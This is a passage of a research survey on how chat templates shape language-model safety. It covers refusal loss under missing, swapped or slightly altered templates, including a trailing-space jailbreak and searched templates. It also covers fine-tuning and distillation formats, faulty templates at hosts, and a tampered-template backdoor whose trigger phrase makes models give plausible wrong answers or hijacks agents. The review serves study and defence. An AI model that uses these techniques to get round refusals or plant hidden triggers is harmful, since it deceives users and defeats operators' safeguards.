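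Gemma's rate of harmful answers barely changes, and the small differences may be noise. The team also tested a non-chat format, which should differ little from sending the request alone. Gemma's rate in that format was 17.75%, 3.25 points higher than with the bare request, and this difference is larger than the gap between its full template and the bare request. On SORRY-Bench, the non-chat format raised the rates by about 8 points for Llama and Qwen and 4 for Gemma. The judges count only harmful answers, so a model that rambles would look safe in all these tests, and the team reported no measure of competence under the altered formats.

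### Another model's template

An engineer who swaps one model for another and forgets to change the template creates a less obvious fault. The input is still formatted as a conversation, but in another model's format, and its control tokens no longer work as control tokens. Jiang and colleagues found that the tokenizers of Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3 each split ChatML's markers into several pieces of ordinary text. Such a model receives some odd punctuation around the words "user" and "assistant" instead of the single token that would mark a turn in its own format.

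Llama-3's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to only 0.2% under ChatML and 1.5% under Vicuna's template, compared with 50% with no template. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the safety a model learns with one template transfers to others. Their results support this for Llama-3 and mostly for Llama-2, but they also show two exceptions. Vicuna was nearly as unsafe under ChatML as with no template, and GPT-3.5 was as unsafe under Vicuna's template as with no template.

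Mistral became safer, with its rate falling from 22.9% with its own template to 9.0% and 4.6% with the borrowed ones. Lin and colleagues swapped templates among several models and also found that most models gave more harmful outputs with the wrong template and that Mistral was the exception. Neither team tested why. Both formats that Jiang and colleagues borrowed label the assistant's turn, which Mistral's own doesn't, and that label may be a stronger cue to refuse. Lin and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because their templates included default instructions, such as being polite and helpful, so a swap could change both the instructions and the markers.

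When Shen and colleagues repeated the swaps, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 56.73% of requests under one borrowed template and 37.50% under the other, far above the 12.50% with no template. This is puzzling because one of the two was ChatML, which uses the same markers as Qwen's own format, so the swap should hardly change the input. Some other difference in the set-up, or the scoring rules, probably accounts for part of the rise, and it would be unwise to conclude from this result that newer models are more fragile under a swapped template.

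### One stray character

Lin and colleagues found the smallest change by accident. An error in another experiment added a space to the end of Vicuna's template, and the model began to comply with harmful requests. They then tested the added space on eight open models with 100 requests from AdvBench, again using refusal phrases to score the responses.

| Model | Normal template | With a space at the end |
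|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The paper counts this as a success against six of the eight models, but four would be fairer, because Falcon was already answering most harmful requests and, with 100 requests, MPT's six-point rise could easily be chance. The effect on the other four is far too big to be chance. The larger versions behaved similarly, with Vicuna-13B going from 1% to 72% and Llama-2-13B staying at 0%.

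The explanation starts with the tokenizer, which usually merges a space into the word after it, because nearly every word in English text follows a space. A space that stands alone as a token is therefore fairly rare. In 10,000 samples of web text, Lin and colleagues found that for every model's tokenizer, the token after a lone space was most often a number. When the input ends in a lone space, the model therefore tends to start its reply with a number, and a reply that starts with "1." usually becomes a list. Lists are a common form for a helpful answer. In a large collection of chatbot conversations without refusals, about 27% of the replies contained one.

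Several observations support this account. None of the models started a reply with a number under the normal template, but many did after the extra space. In the affected models, the most probable first tokens with and without the space also had little in common, whereas in Llama-2 and Llama-3 the two sets overlapped heavily.

Llama-2 seems to have resisted the attack because it starts every reply with a space, so an extra space at the end of the template is just the token it would have generated next. Lin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instructions, one with a space at the start of each reply and one without. The attack then succeeded on 23% of requests to the first copy and 99% to the second, which is good causal evidence for this explanation. The protection is narrow, though, since appending punctuation marks instead of a space still broke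 the first copy's refusals. Llama-3's resistance has not been tested in a comparable way.

Position matters as much as the character. On Vicuna, a space at the start of the template, or before or after the user's message, left the rate at 3%. Lin and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. The share of attention that the last position $T$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{\exp(x_T^{\top} H x_j)}{\sum_{r=1}^{T} \exp(x_T^{\top} H x_r)}$$

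where $x_j$ is the vector for the token at position $j$ and $H$ combines learned weights. A token inserted earlier adds one term to the sum at the bottom, which shrinks all the other shares by the same factor. A token added at the end takes the place of $x_T$ in every term, so it can redirect attention completely. They prove that some vector in that place would push the attention on any small set of safety-relevant tokens close to zero. The proof requires $H$ to be positive definite, which trained models needn't satisfy, and the vector it finds may not match any real token. The experiment on position is the stronger argument.

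The extra space did little harm to Mistral's other abilities. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 38.67% to 36.32%, while its rate of harmful answers nearly tripled. Some replies became incoherent, and characters other than a space produced more gibberish. But accuracy fell too little for a general decline in ability to explain the loss of refusals.

### Deliberate search

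An engineer could make any of these crude changes by mistake. Shen and colleagues studied what a determined person could do deliberately. Their program makes many small changes to a template's parts, tests each version on harmful requests and general questions, and keeps the versions that produce harmful answers without reducing accuracy.

Across twelve open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the best template for each model got harmful answers to an average of 90.5% of AdvBench requests. At least one of each model's five best templates succeeded on an average of 98.2% of requests. Accuracy on the general questions fell by only 1.1% on average. On Llama-2-7B, searching over just one of five parts of the template, such as the role markers or the system message, got harmful answers to between 27% and 60% of requests.

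This is the clearest evidence that a model can stop refusing without losing competence. It is a worst case, though, because the team picked each model's best templates by their results on the same benchmark it reports, and the search favored templates that kept accuracy high. The averages therefore show what a search can find, and are weak evidence of how a model behaves after an ordinary template mistake.

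The team tested the commercial models GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Callers can't change these models' templates, so the team placed altered template text inside ordinary messages. On 100 requests, the best version succeeded 40% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and the best five together succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. It isn't clear that these models processed the inserted text as a template. Any strange prompt can act as a jailbreak, so this result is weaker evidence about templates than the results on open models. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also several generations old.

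### Why models differ

Vicuna and Llama-2 come from the same base model and split text into the same tokens, yet under ChatML Vicuna gave harmful answers to 37.9% of requests and Llama-2 to 3.3%. The difference comes from the training that followed the base model, not from vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues describe Llama-2's safety training as strong, and without a template Llama-2 gave far fewer harmful answers than the other three open models.

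The cue that triggers refusals also seems to differ between models. Llama-3 refuses in almost any format that looks like a conversation, and fails when the conversational form is removed. GPT-3.5's refusals seem tied to its own markers, since a plain dialogue format worked no better than raw text. Mixing up two chat formats would break refusals in a model that depends on its own markers, but not in one that responds to any conversational format. The claim about GPT-3.5 is an inference from two numbers, because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the model.

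Larger models may resist crude template changes better. In Shen and colleagues' test, Jiang and colleagues' single most effective change succeeded on an average of 42.6% of requests across all twelve models, but 22.3% across the six larger ones, which have between 13 and 70 billion parameters. Size helped much less against the deliberate search, where the best template still succeeded on 86.3% of requests.

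Training is the only factor that researchers have deliberately changed while measuring the effect. Lin and colleagues trained with a space at the start of each reply. Jiang and colleagues trained Vicuna to refuse under altered templates, which made it much harder to break with them but somewhat reduced its general quality.

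## Fine-tuning with one template and deploying with another

Developers often fine-tune a released chat model on their own examples to make it better at one task. Afterwards, the model often refuses fewer harmful requests, even when the examples contain nothing harmful. The size of the drop depends partly on the format of the examples and on whether the deployed model uses that same format.

### How harmless examples erode refusals

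Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of Dolly and Alpaca, two general question-and-answer datasets, that omit safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds. In every combination, the fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench than the original model. Safety declined far less when Llama was trained on its own answers to the same questions, so the damage seems to come from new content or a new style in the answers rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

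One common explanation is forgetting: training fits the weights to the new examples, and nothing in those examples rewards keeping the refusals. *SafeTune* (2026) cites evidence that safety depends on a small part of the weights, which ordinary task training overwrites. The format plausibly matters because chat models tie refusals to the template tokens just before the reply. Every harmless example in the chat template trains the model to go straight from those tokens to a helpful answer. Budathoki and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis.

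The effect of fine-tuning on safety varies. In *NeST* (2026), the average attack success rate across ten fine-tuned models rose from 44.5% to 53.8%. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found no consistent direction of change across several lightweight fine-tuning methods, some of which often made models safer. The random seed also affects the result. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the harmful requests, depending only on the seed.

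### Training without a safety prompt and deploying with one

The usual advice is to train and deploy a model in the same format, so that its inputs in deployment look familiar. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, tested whether following that advice makes models less safe. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in each of five formats and tested each resulting model in all five. Three of the formats used Llama's chat markers. One used them alone, one added the Alpaca model's standard wording around the question, and one added the safety prompt from Meta's Llama 2 paper, which tells the model to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe.

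To measure safety, the team collected 400 direct harmful requests, called DirectHarm4, from four categories that fine-tuned models were prone to answer. GPT-4 graded the replies, and only the worst grade counted as a successful attack. The table shows the attack success rate for those three formats, with accuracy on the mathematics problems in brackets.

| Format in fine-tuning | Deployed with markers only | Deployed with Alpaca wording | Deployed with safety prompt |
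|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% (20.32%) | 4.75% (20.62%) | 0.00% (6.52%) |
| Markers only | 11.00% (33.39%) | 20.50% (24.74%) | 1.08% (30.00%) |
| Alpaca wording | 8.08% (15.57%) | 46.42% (33.08%) | 1.00% (21.76%) |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% (31.59%) | 18.92% (31.01%) | 18.08% (33.51%) |

Using the safety prompt during both fine-tuning and deployment produced a less safe model (18.08%) than never using it (11.00%). Fine-tuning with only the markers and adding the safety prompt at deployment gave 1.08%, but reduced accuracy by about three and a half points. Lyu and colleagues call this method "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

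A mismatch between the two formats isn't enough by itself to preserve safety. The model fine-tuned with only the markers gave harmful answers almost twice as often under the Alpaca wording as in its own format. Adding a safety prompt at deployment seems to help when fine-tuning didn't include one. When the team fine-tuned with one safety prompt and deployed with a different one, safety still dropped noticeably.

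On their conference poster, Lyu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning in one format may completely "overload" what the model does in that format. In the other format, they suggest, the model can still apply its new skill but also follows the safety instructions. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. When tested with the safety prompt, the model solved 6.52% of the problems before fine-tuning and 30.00% after fine-tuning without the prompt. The skill carried over to the other format without most of the damage to safety. Lyu and colleagues offer their explanation as a guess, and no experiment in the paper tests it directly.

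They also tried the recipe on other models and datasets. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4, always with the safety prompt at deployment. OpenOrca is a general instruction dataset and ChatDoctor is a medical one.

| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Markers only in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 0.00% | 18.08% | 1.08% |
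| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75% | 27.00% | 4.50% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 4.50% | 48.00% | 19.00% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, OpenOrca | 0.75% | 21.50% | 2.50% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ChatDoctor | 1.05% | 3.75% | 1.50% |

The recipe helped in every row, but Mistral still answered about four times as many harmful requests as before fine-tuning. The recipe also protected Llama less well against GCG, an attack that adds optimised strings of text to a request. GCG succeeded 2% of the time before fine-tuning, 15% after fine-tuning with the recipe, and about 37% when the same fine-tuned model was used without the safety prompt. All of these models date from 2023.

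### Adding safety examples

A developer can also mix refusals into the training data. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies to the mathematics problems, using the same format for both. With the safety prompt in both stages, the rate on DirectHarm4 fell from 15.75% to 2.50% (these figures come from single runs, so they differ a little from the averages above). With the Alpaca wording in both stages, it fell from 46.42% to 1.25%.

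The requests in the added safety examples were short, direct demands, much like those in DirectHarm4. To test whether the examples also protected against other kinds of requests, the team had GPT-4 write 100 requests that start like a GSM8K problem and end with a harmful demand. With the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and deployment, the model complied with 38 of these without the safety examples and 12 with them. When it was fine-tuned with only the markers and deployed with the safety prompt, it complied with 5 without the examples and 4 with them. Safety examples seem to protect mainly against requests that resemble them, whereas adding the safety prompt only at deployment also worked on an unfamiliar type. But all 100 requests end in versions of a single harmful demand, so the test covers only one unfamiliar type.

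### Distillation in two formats

Budathoki and colleagues studied *knowledge distillation*, in which a small model (the student) learns partly from a larger one (the teacher). The student's training objective combined two terms with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which is lower when the student gives the reference answer a higher probability. The second is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is lower when the student's next-token probabilities are closer to the teacher's.

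The teachers were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each taught a smaller model from the same developer, and all six models were instruction-tuned. Training used 11,435 harmless examples from Dolly, either in the chat template or without control tokens, and the tests used the chat template. The table gives attack success rates on four benchmarks. Utility is the average ROUGE-L score on four sets of harmless instructions. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer.

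| Student | Format in distillation | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (as released) | 2.98% | 7.25% | 26.72% | 12.18% | 19.84 |
| | Non-chat | 3.07% | 6.00% | 27.36% | 29.81% | 24.75 |
| | Chat | 4.99% | 8.75% | 30.86% | 39.75% | 29.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None (as released) | 0.00% | 1.50% | 16.04% | 11.56% | 22.35 |
| | Non-chat | 0.00% | 1.50% | 19.18% | 14.25% | 23.63 |
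| | Chat | 4.00% | 6.50% | 51.36% | 19.56% | 30.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None (as released) | 0.00% | 2.75% | 36.29% | 17.69% | 22.46 |
| | Non-chat | 1.06% | 3.25% | 34.93% | 17.81% | 23.96 |
| | Chat | 5.87% | 11.00% | 40.99% | 30.81% | 28.95 |

Distillation in the chat format produced a less safe student than distillation in the non-chat format in all twelve comparisons. The gap ranged from under two points for Llama on AdvBench to 32 for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Llama's 29.81% after non-chat distillation looks like an outlier, because two other versions of the distillation objective gave 12.56% and 12.5% for the same student and format.

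### The teacher's format or the student's

In normal distillation, both models receive the training text in the same format. With Gemma and Llama, Budathoki and colleagues formatted the text separately for each model and concluded that the student's template is the main cause of the loss.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
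|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-chat | Non-chat | 19.18% | 14.25% | 27.36% | 29.81% |
| Non-chat | Chat | 16.90% | 12.50% | 26.36% | 11.44% |
| Chat | Non-chat | 18.33% | 12.75% | 28.33% | 13.44% |
| Chat | Chat | 51.36% | 19.56% | 30.86% | 39.75% |

The results don't support that conclusion. With a non-chat teacher, switching Gemma's student to the chat format slightly lowered the SORRY-Bench rate, from 19.18% to 18.33%. The rate reached 51.36% only when both models used the chat format. The paper's case for the student rests on the two rows where only one model uses the chat format. Safety is worse on every benchmark when that model is the student, but by two points or less. Elsewhere the paper attributes the damage mainly to using the chat format for both models, which is the better interpretation.

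The student's format does matter when there is no teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Gemma-2-9B's SORRY-Bench score from 12.05% to 46.36% in the chat format, but only to 12.58% in the non-chat format. Ordinary fine-tuning also makes up half of the distillation objective, so it's odd that a chat-format student with a non-chat teacher lost so little safety. Perhaps the mismatched teacher kept the student close to its starting point. Utility scores for the mixed conditions would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

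### The refusal direction

To see what had changed inside the students, the team compared each model's average internal state on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the *refusal direction*:

$$r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

They then measured how closely a student's direction matched the released model's (a cosine similarity of 1 means identical) and how far apart harmful and harmless requests lay along it.

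| Student | Similarity after non-chat | Similarity after chat | Separation as released | Separation after non-chat | Separation after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.99 | 0.53 | 368.78 | 355.76 | 175.60 |
| Llama | 0.97 | 0.75 | 20.38 | 20.87 | 18.48 |
| Qwen | 0.99 | 0.54 | 118.45 | 110.69 | 83.21 |

Chat-format distillation rotated the direction in all three students. Gemma, which had the largest loss on SORRY-Bench, also lost the most separation. However, the harmless requests came from Dolly, the dataset the students trained on. Chat-format training may have changed only how the students represent Dolly questions, which would rotate the measured direction even if they handled harmful requests the same way as before.

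In a test on 40 harmful requests, removing the direction from the chat-trained students raised the attack success rate from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen. Llama's rate fell, but nine of its 40 answers had become repetitive or off-topic. Adding the released model's direction to the non-chat students lowered the rate in all three. This is some causal evidence that the direction influences refusals, but it doesn't show that losing the direction caused the damage, because the team added it to the students that had kept it and not to the chat-trained ones.

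### What the safer format costs

Non-chat distillation preserved more safety, but the students also learned less. Gemma and Qwen gained less than a quarter of the utility that chat-format distillation gave them. They may have stayed safe in the chat template largely because the training hardly changed their behavior there. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because Llama's non-chat student had lower utility but a higher HarmBench rate than a Llama model fine-tuned in the chat format. That comparison relies on the doubtful 29.81% figure.

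The training also appears to have reduced safety in the non-chat format. On SORRY-Bench, the non-chat Gemma student gave harmful answers to 40.99% of requests in that format, compared with 19.92% for the released model. The non-chat Qwen student was slightly less safe in that format than the chat-trained one (57.65% against 54.09%).

Mixing the formats gives some models a better trade-off between utility and safety. With half of the examples in the chat template, Llama reached a utility of 28.62, close to the full 29.03, and its SORRY-Bench rate was 28.18%. Gemma also reached nearly full utility with this mixture, but its SORRY-Bench rate rose to 38.94%.

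### Later tests and the developer's choice

Direct replications of Lyu and colleagues' recipe on newer models seem rare. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) compares its method with seven others, and the recipe isn't among them. Budathoki and colleagues found support for the general idea that the training format matters, but they varied the control tokens, not a safety prompt.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) reversed the recipe by training a 3B reasoning model with a safety prompt and testing it without one, because people who download a model may never add the prompt. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. This doesn't contradict the 2024 results, since the training directly rewarded refusing harmful requests. The result is also weak evidence about the prompt's effect. A comparison run with the same prompt,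 but without a penalty for moving away from the original weights, lowered unsafe responses only to 13.8%, a drop that could be due to chance.

For a developer who controls the deployed system prompt, the 2024 recipe takes little effort and is worth trying. The developer leaves the safety prompt out of the training data, includes refusals of the kinds of harmful request the product is likely to get, and adds the safety prompt at deployment. Dropping the chat template from training as well is harder to justify if the model then barely learns the task. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) argues that this trade-off between safety and learning the task is avoidable, and describes a method that estimates the safety risk during training and restricts the weight updates accordingly.

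A developer who releases the fine-tuned weights can't rely on the recipe, because it protects the model only while users keep the safety prompt. The fine-tuned Llama-2 answered 1.08% of the harmful requests with the prompt and 11.00% without it, which is four times the rate before fine-tuning.

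## Wrong or tampered templates at third-party hosts and in local software

An open-weight model's chat template passes through several files and programs, usually maintained by different people, before it formats any messages. An error in any of them can give the model input unlike anything in its post-training, which often weakens refusals. Someone can also change the template on purpose.

### From the developer's release to the serving program

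A developer normally publishes the template alongside the weights, in the tokenizer's configuration file. Most templates are small programs in Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops. A template's output depends on the messages and on other values the calling software passes in, including a switch that adds the generation prompt at the end.

Many people never use the developer's own files. Developers typically release full-precision weights, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, and volunteers convert these to GGUF, a single-file format for *quantized* models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory. The chat template is a text entry in the GGUF file's metadata. If the developer later corrects the original template, the converted file keeps the old one until someone replaces it.

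The serving program then runs that entry with its own version of Jinja2, or uses its own template instead. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, falls back on the ChatML format when a file has no template. Ollama, another local program, keeps a template for each model, with a flag that determines whether the model may receive tools.

In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent four serving programs the same request, which offered the model a set of tools. Ollama rejected it for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before either model ran, but llama.cpp ran the same GGUF weights and returned text. With its default settings, vLLM rejected the request for both models they tried. SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as ordinary text. These behaviors can change with each release.

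The software that ran Tang and Zheng's test saved the error message from each rejected request as if the model had written it, so a simple count gave Gemma-3-4B a score of 0% even though the model never answered those requests. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt text instead, every reply the model completed contained a valid tool call. The same flaw in a safety test could overstate a model's safety, because a judge model would presumably score the error messages as harmless replies.

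Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 ways to run open-weight models: 121 programs that people install themselves, 51 hosting platforms and 28 routers that pass requests on to hosts. Of 2,257 papers that used such models and shared no code, only 36% named the program, platform or router used.

### Typical faults and how they show

| Fault | What happens to the input or output | What a user sees |
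|---|---|---|
| No system role in the template | The software rejects the system prompt or leaves it out | An error, or a fluent reply that ignores the operator's instructions |
| Doubled start token | The input begins with two start-of-text tokens | Normal-looking replies that are wrong more often |
| Wrong end marker | The software waits for a token that the model doesn't produce | A reply that runs on, sometimes into an invented user message |
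| Missing reasoning markers | The software can't separate the reasoning from the answer, or the model skips the reasoning | Reasoning inside the answer, or a hasty answer |
| Missing generation prompt | The input stops after the user's message | Text that continues the conversation instead of answering |

A doubled start token is harder to catch than faults that cause errors or rambling, and it can go unnoticed for a long time. Pape and colleagues formatted their prompts in advance and configured Ollama not to change them, but Ollama still added a start token. When they removed it, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 74.30% to 82.64%. The same correction added 7.35 points for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on Ollama and 4.70 points on LMDeploy, another serving program. Qwen3 4B, whose format has no start token, did not have this problem. The team didn't test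 whether the extra token also changes refusals.

A missing generation prompt caused the best-documented failure, which involved vLLM and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that, on a set of 4,000 test requests, the model made 1,286 successful tool calls through Moonshot's own API but only 218 on vLLM. Most of the failures disappeared when the prompts were formatted outside vLLM and sent to it as finished text, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

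For security reasons, vLLM passed a template function only the settings that the function explicitly declared. Kimi's function accepted the generation-prompt setting but did not declare it, so vLLM dropped the setting without raising an error. Moonshot fixed this by declaring the setting.

That exposed a second fault, which occurred only in conversations that already contained a tool call. vLLM converted the empty text of the message containing that call into a list, and Kimi's template wrote the list's programming notation into the prompt.

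After both fixes and a smaller one, the number of successful calls rose to 1,007 according to the post's table, or 971 according to its text. In many of the remaining errors, the model called a tool that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can choose, so the template didn't cause this part of the gap.

### One model at many hosts

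Customers of a commercial host usually can't run such an experiment because they see only the replies, but comparisons between hosts show how much those replies can differ. In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested the model at about a dozen hosts on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) records the median scores over 32 runs, on 15 August and again five days later. Each of the test's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points.

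| Host | 15 August | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

A Microsoft employee attributed Azure's score to the service running an old version of vLLM, which ignored the requested reasoning effort and treated every request as medium. The gpt-oss format puts the effort in the system message, so the model received a different instruction from the one the customer had chosen. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Willison found no explanation for Amazon's.

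Scores for the same model still varied by host in 2026. *Token Arena* (2026) found a 9.5-point gap on the same competition among 19 services running gpt-oss-120b. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) began scoring hosts against its own copy of each model, run according to the developer's instructions. On a tool-calling test, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, against 37% for the reference copy, because they format and parse tool calls differently. The worst hosts of GLM-5.2 scored no more than half as high as the reference copy on a reasoning test because they cut replies off too early. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference copy.

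Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests vendors of its Kimi models by sending each one the same conversations. It checks when the model calls a tool and whether the calls are valid, then compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*). In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 calls through Moonshot's API and 1,703 through the host Fireworks, all of them valid. A model can therefore call tools less often than it should even when every call it makes through a host is valid. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* cites a host of an earlier Kimi model that scored 38.45 points below the official version on a similarity measure.

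Few of these gaps have a known cause, and even fewer are known to come from a template fault. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot traced a significant share of user-reported anomalies to wrong sampling settings. Quantization, output limits and old software can also lower a score. Engineers could identify the faults at Azure and in vLLM only because they had access to the software.

Price is little help in choosing a host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts charge within 5% of the developer's price for popular models but differ much more in speed. With a router, the host can also change from one request to the next. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, by Higton, Tucker and Barrie, shows that for this reason, using an open-weight model at temperature zero isn't enough to make results from OpenRouter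 reproducible.

### Safety across hosts

All of these comparisons measured accuracy, tool use or speed. Nobody appears to have published refusal rates for the same open-weight model across the main commercial hosts, so it isn't known how often these hosts' faulty templates weaken refusals, or by how much.

Pape and colleagues came closest to testing this for software that people run themselves. They tested two models on JailbreakBench with the reference software and five serving programs. Llama 3.1 8B consistently resisted the attacks, which succeeded 2.0% of the time on vLLM. The attack success rate for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model was 51.8% on vLLM and varied by 8.9 percentage points across the programs. This result is little evidence about the effect of templates, because the team had applied the correct one in advance. The variation may be mostly noise, because tiny numerical differences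 between programs can change a model's answers and the test has only 100 harmful requests.

Durner reports that gpt-oss-20b's results on security evaluations sometimes differed by 10 points or more between two set-ups. The set-ups used different graphics cards and serving programs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) included safety in its comparison of official APIs with "shadow APIs", its term for resellers that don't disclose where they send requests. The paper cautions that a difference from the official API doesn't reveal its cause, and some of these services may be running a different model from the one they advertise. Researchers who test refusals through such a service could publish a safety score for the wrong model.

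### Deliberate tampering

In the attack that Fogel and colleagues studied, someone downloads a GGUF file, edits its template but not its weights, and uploads it again under a plausible name. The edited template produces the same text as the original until a user's message contains a certain ordinary phrase, when it adds a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. The user sees only the reply.

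The team tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions: with the original or the edited template, and with or without the trigger phrase. The hidden instruction in the edited template told the model to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no phrase. Adding only the phrase or only the edited template changed accuracy by 1.7 points on average, but using both reduced it to 14.8%. Since neither had much effect alone, the drop must come from the hidden instruction.

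Accuracy varied widely between models. When the instruction was active, Llama-3.1-70B answered 0.2% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-4B answered 67.6%. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better tend to be more vulnerable, though they acknowledge that they haven't shown causation. Results differed by less than 5% on average across four serving programs, as expected when every program runs the same template.

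They also tested agents, models that act through tools. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the hidden instruction succeeded in 60.9% of cases with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with gpt-oss-20b and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the phrase, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Most of the failed attacks on Qwen failed because the model concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning, not because it recognised the attack.

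Common defences look for malicious instructions in documents and web pages, so they did little against an instruction that arrived with the system prompt. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the attack success rate against Mistral from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

None of these tests measured refusals, so the study doesn't show how well a hidden instruction could get a model to answer harmful requests. The team made the tampered files itself, so the study doesn't estimate how common such files are either. They could be hidden among the more than 1.8 million GGUF files that Hugging Face hosted in April 2026. Those files were spread across about 180,000 repositories but had 3,130 distinct templates. On average, about 57 repositories share each template, so the platform could feasibly review every distinct template once.

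Hugging Face's security scans passed a tampered file that the team uploaded and later removed. When the team reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided it wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for the models they download. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

An operator can use the same privileged position to make a model safer. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that remove role markers from the user's text and label it as untrusted. Together with a safety-oriented system prompt, these templates raised refusals of jailbreak prompts by 12.5% on average, and the models refused none of the harmless test questions. The figure doesn't separate the templates' effect from the system prompt's.

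### Checking a template

The most direct check is to compare the tokens the model receives with those produced by a trusted copy of the template. For example, suppose a user sends only the word "Hello" to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first column of tokens below shows the correct sequence, and the others show two of the faults described above.

| Position | Correct | Doubled start token | Missing generation prompt |
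|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start of text | start of text | start of text |
| 2 | header opens | start of text | header opens |
| 3 | "user" | header opens | "user" |
| 4 | header closes | "user" | header closes |
| 5 | double line break | header closes | double line break |
| 6 | "Hello" | double line break | "Hello" |
| 7 | end of turn | "Hello" | end of turn |
| 8 | header opens | end of turn | |
| 9 | "assistant" | header opens | |
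| 10 | header closes | "assistant" | |
| 11 | double line break | header closes | |
| 12 | | double line break | |

The doubled start token shows up at position 2 and the missing generation prompt at position 8. The model might well return a friendly greeting in all three cases, so reading the reply wouldn't reveal either fault. For the most subtle problems, the vLLM post recommends checking the token numbers, which vLLM can return to the caller.

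Commercial hosts don't generally show customers this sequence, but many report the number of input tokens they charged for. The correct count here is 11, so a count of 12 or 7 would reveal a problem. The test is crude, because a host that adds its own system prompt will also report a higher count, and replacing a correct marker with a wrong one leaves the count unchanged.

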